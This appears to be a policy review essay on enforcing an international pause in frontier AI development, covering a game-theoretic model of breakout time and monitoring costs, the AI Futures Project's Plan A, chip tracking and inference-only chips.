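A limit can also fail before anyone breaks it, if a violator could move too fast for the others to respond. The forum post *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* uses a measure from the nuclear deal with Iran, the time a violator would need to reach a dangerous level of capability. The post argues that pausing at a higher level leaves less time, because stronger models speed up work on their successors.

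Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this concern into a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop research that makes AI more capable and to continue research that makes it safer. Either can then resume in secret. The payoffs to the side that picks the row are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
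|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The calculation assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one races and gets it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

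Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the rate per month at which it would expose a secret advance, and costs each country 27*m*. Let *w* be the *response window*, the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to answer. If the discovery comes in time, the other country resumes too and both get 1.0. The violator escapes discovery with probability *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so compliance pays if

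2.5 ≥ 3.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0(1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>), that is, if *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

A shorter window requires more intense monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains when both restrain instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. For both conditions to hold, the window must be long enough. If *C* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* from an unanswered advance and *R* from mutual racing, and *η* is the cost of a unit of monitoring, the requirement is

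*w* ≥ *η* ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/(*C* − *R*).

With Gan's numbers the right-hand side is 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the *critical window*.

The time the leader has to respond to the follower is the time the follower would need to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because most of the follower's progress had come from copying and there is less and less to copy once the leader halts. The figure is close to the 13 months implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate for Chinese developers, but Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

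The window then shrinks, because Gan assumes that both countries' computing power doubles every six months even while they obey the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
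| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value in the last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. It moves to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Even at the original cost, they never agree if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader does, it lasts until month 25.5, because restraint becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both.

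In the model, the minimum monitoring that makes compliance worthwhile would expose only 32% of secret advances in time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovery within the initial 12-month window would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the date is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. In the model, a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause is overtaken and still finishes first after it resumes, so the follower wins only if a temporary lead is enough. The model has no false alarms, and its monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, so it omits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman consider central.

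Gan also considers the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so its threat to resume is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable and the threat more credible, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

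### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a much longer pause. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research is open to view.

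Semafor reports that critics who want faster AI progress reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his group wants the growth AI could bring, but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it. Under Gan's model, a five-year pause faces a separate difficulty even if the danger is real, because it would last about three times as long as the agreement in the model's main example.

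Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause, in which the two countries could make monitoring cheaper and practise it. But it pauses at a more dangerous point than Gan's example, which freezes AI when it can automate machine learning engineering, near the start of the rapid progress that the model describes. Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, where research in the model runs up to ten times as fast for the same computing power, so a violator could have far less than 12 months' work to do. The plan would probably need to restrict the growth of computing power during the pause, as well as monitor how the countries use it.

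For a pause within the United States alone, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a shorter limit. Congress could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until there are rules that would let training resume.

### Tracking chips before anyone agrees to a limit

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to prepare now so that they could still restrain AI later if they chose to. Governments would gather and track chips much as the institute's draft treaty requires, but would start before agreeing to any limit. Barnett argues that this would cost relatively little today. Governments would need much the same system whether they wanted to slow, steer or halt AI.

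The argument for haste rests on how hard each kind of failure is to reverse. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by this measure:

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; AI companies gain too much influence; someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips spread beyond tracking; chip production spreads to more places; society comes to depend on AI |
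| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods improve; someone creates or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

A government can reopen failed talks about inspections, but it cannot make researchers forget a better training method. Chips are also much easier to find before their first sale than after several resales. Untracked chips gradually wear out, but better training methods may make the remaining chips more useful faster than wear reduces the stock.

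Barnett acknowledges that nobody may recognise the point of no return, and so recommends caution. This is a reasonable argument for a register of large groups of chips, which would leave governments free to decide against a limit. It is less persuasive for restrictions on research, which have drawbacks from the first day. Once a dangerous model existed, the register would not be enough, because a few chips can run a finished model.

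### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a *hardwired pause*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Countries would phase out the older chips as replacements arrived.

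Inference-only chips are possible because training requires operations that running a model does not, and designers can restrict those operations. To answer a question, a chip reads the model's weights and calculates an output. To train the model, it must also work out how each weight should change, store the results and write new weights, usually while exchanging data with thousands of other chips. The strictest design builds one approved model's weights into the circuit, so that nobody can alter them. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only models that have passed safety tests.

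Current inference chips would not be good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Amazon's Inferentia, which is built for running models but could probably be adapted for training without much effort. It rates developing suitable chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, and predicts that people would work hard to get round the chips' limits. Until the new chips arrived, the pause would depend on monitoring the old ones.

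### Whether a hardwired pause could last ten years

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the working paper, are more confident than Gan about how long a pause could last. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, they claim that it could continue for a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. They argue that going well beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a violator would have to disguise this use of chips, for example as a profitable service for customers.

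Scher and colleagues' condition about efficiency is demanding. Suppose the forbidden run is ten times the size of today's and needs a million chips. If the computing needed kept falling threefold a year, 17 chips would be enough after ten years. If it fell only twofold a year, the run would still need almost 1,000 chips, but they are unsure intelligence agencies could find that many. They think agencies probably could find 10,000, but the run would still need that many only if the computing needed fell no more than about 1.6-fold a year. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if it makes research much slower, which it might, since few researchers would have chips to test new training methods on.

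The existing stock of AI chips is the most immediate problem. Fithian argues that these chips leave long paper trails because businesses report expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. This should work for honest American companies, but smuggled chips have no such records, and a government that hides its own chips does not need a deduction. The three-author article that Mint published in English admits that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census. Fithian also says tools for checking old chips are still in development, though he thinks frontier runs are large enough to leave a good margin for error.

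Replacing the chips would be expensive. At the 2025 price of an H100, 100,000 chips cost about $3 billion, and owners would want to use them for their full working life. A gradual phase-out would reduce the loss but leave the old chips available for longer. Chips with a built-in model have been unattractive because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback, but an owner still could not correct a flaw in the model without replacing the chip. The three authors add that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

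A pause enforced through chips would also allow some kinds of progress. The philosopher Wesley Holliday points out that AI could not improve itself by training successors on inference-only chips. It could still use those chips to look for better training methods, which someone could then test on a hidden stock of older chips. The techniques described in *Beyond Training* would also keep working, because they need only a finished model and more computing power. Rules about which models may run would not prevent such progress if the approved models were already good researchers.

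Control of the supply chain is the proposal's main strength. The Dutch company ASML relies on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors in its chip-printing machines. Fithian says China has come closest to building the whole chain at home, but it can make only the second-best type of machine and still needs foreign parts. He thinks the other suppliers could slow a superpower that refused to join but would find it much harder to stop one. The plan therefore assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China in pausing too.

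If both did join, the new chips would address the cause of Gan's shrinking window, the growth of computing power during the pause. With no new training chips, a secret project that started in the third year would have no more of them than one that started in the first, though it might have better methods. A country that wanted to resume openly would first have to restart production, which would give its rival some warning. The same delay would apply if everyone agreed that training had become safe. Under the proposal, some training chips would remain at internationally governed research sites, so scientists could at least continue declared experiments in the meantime.
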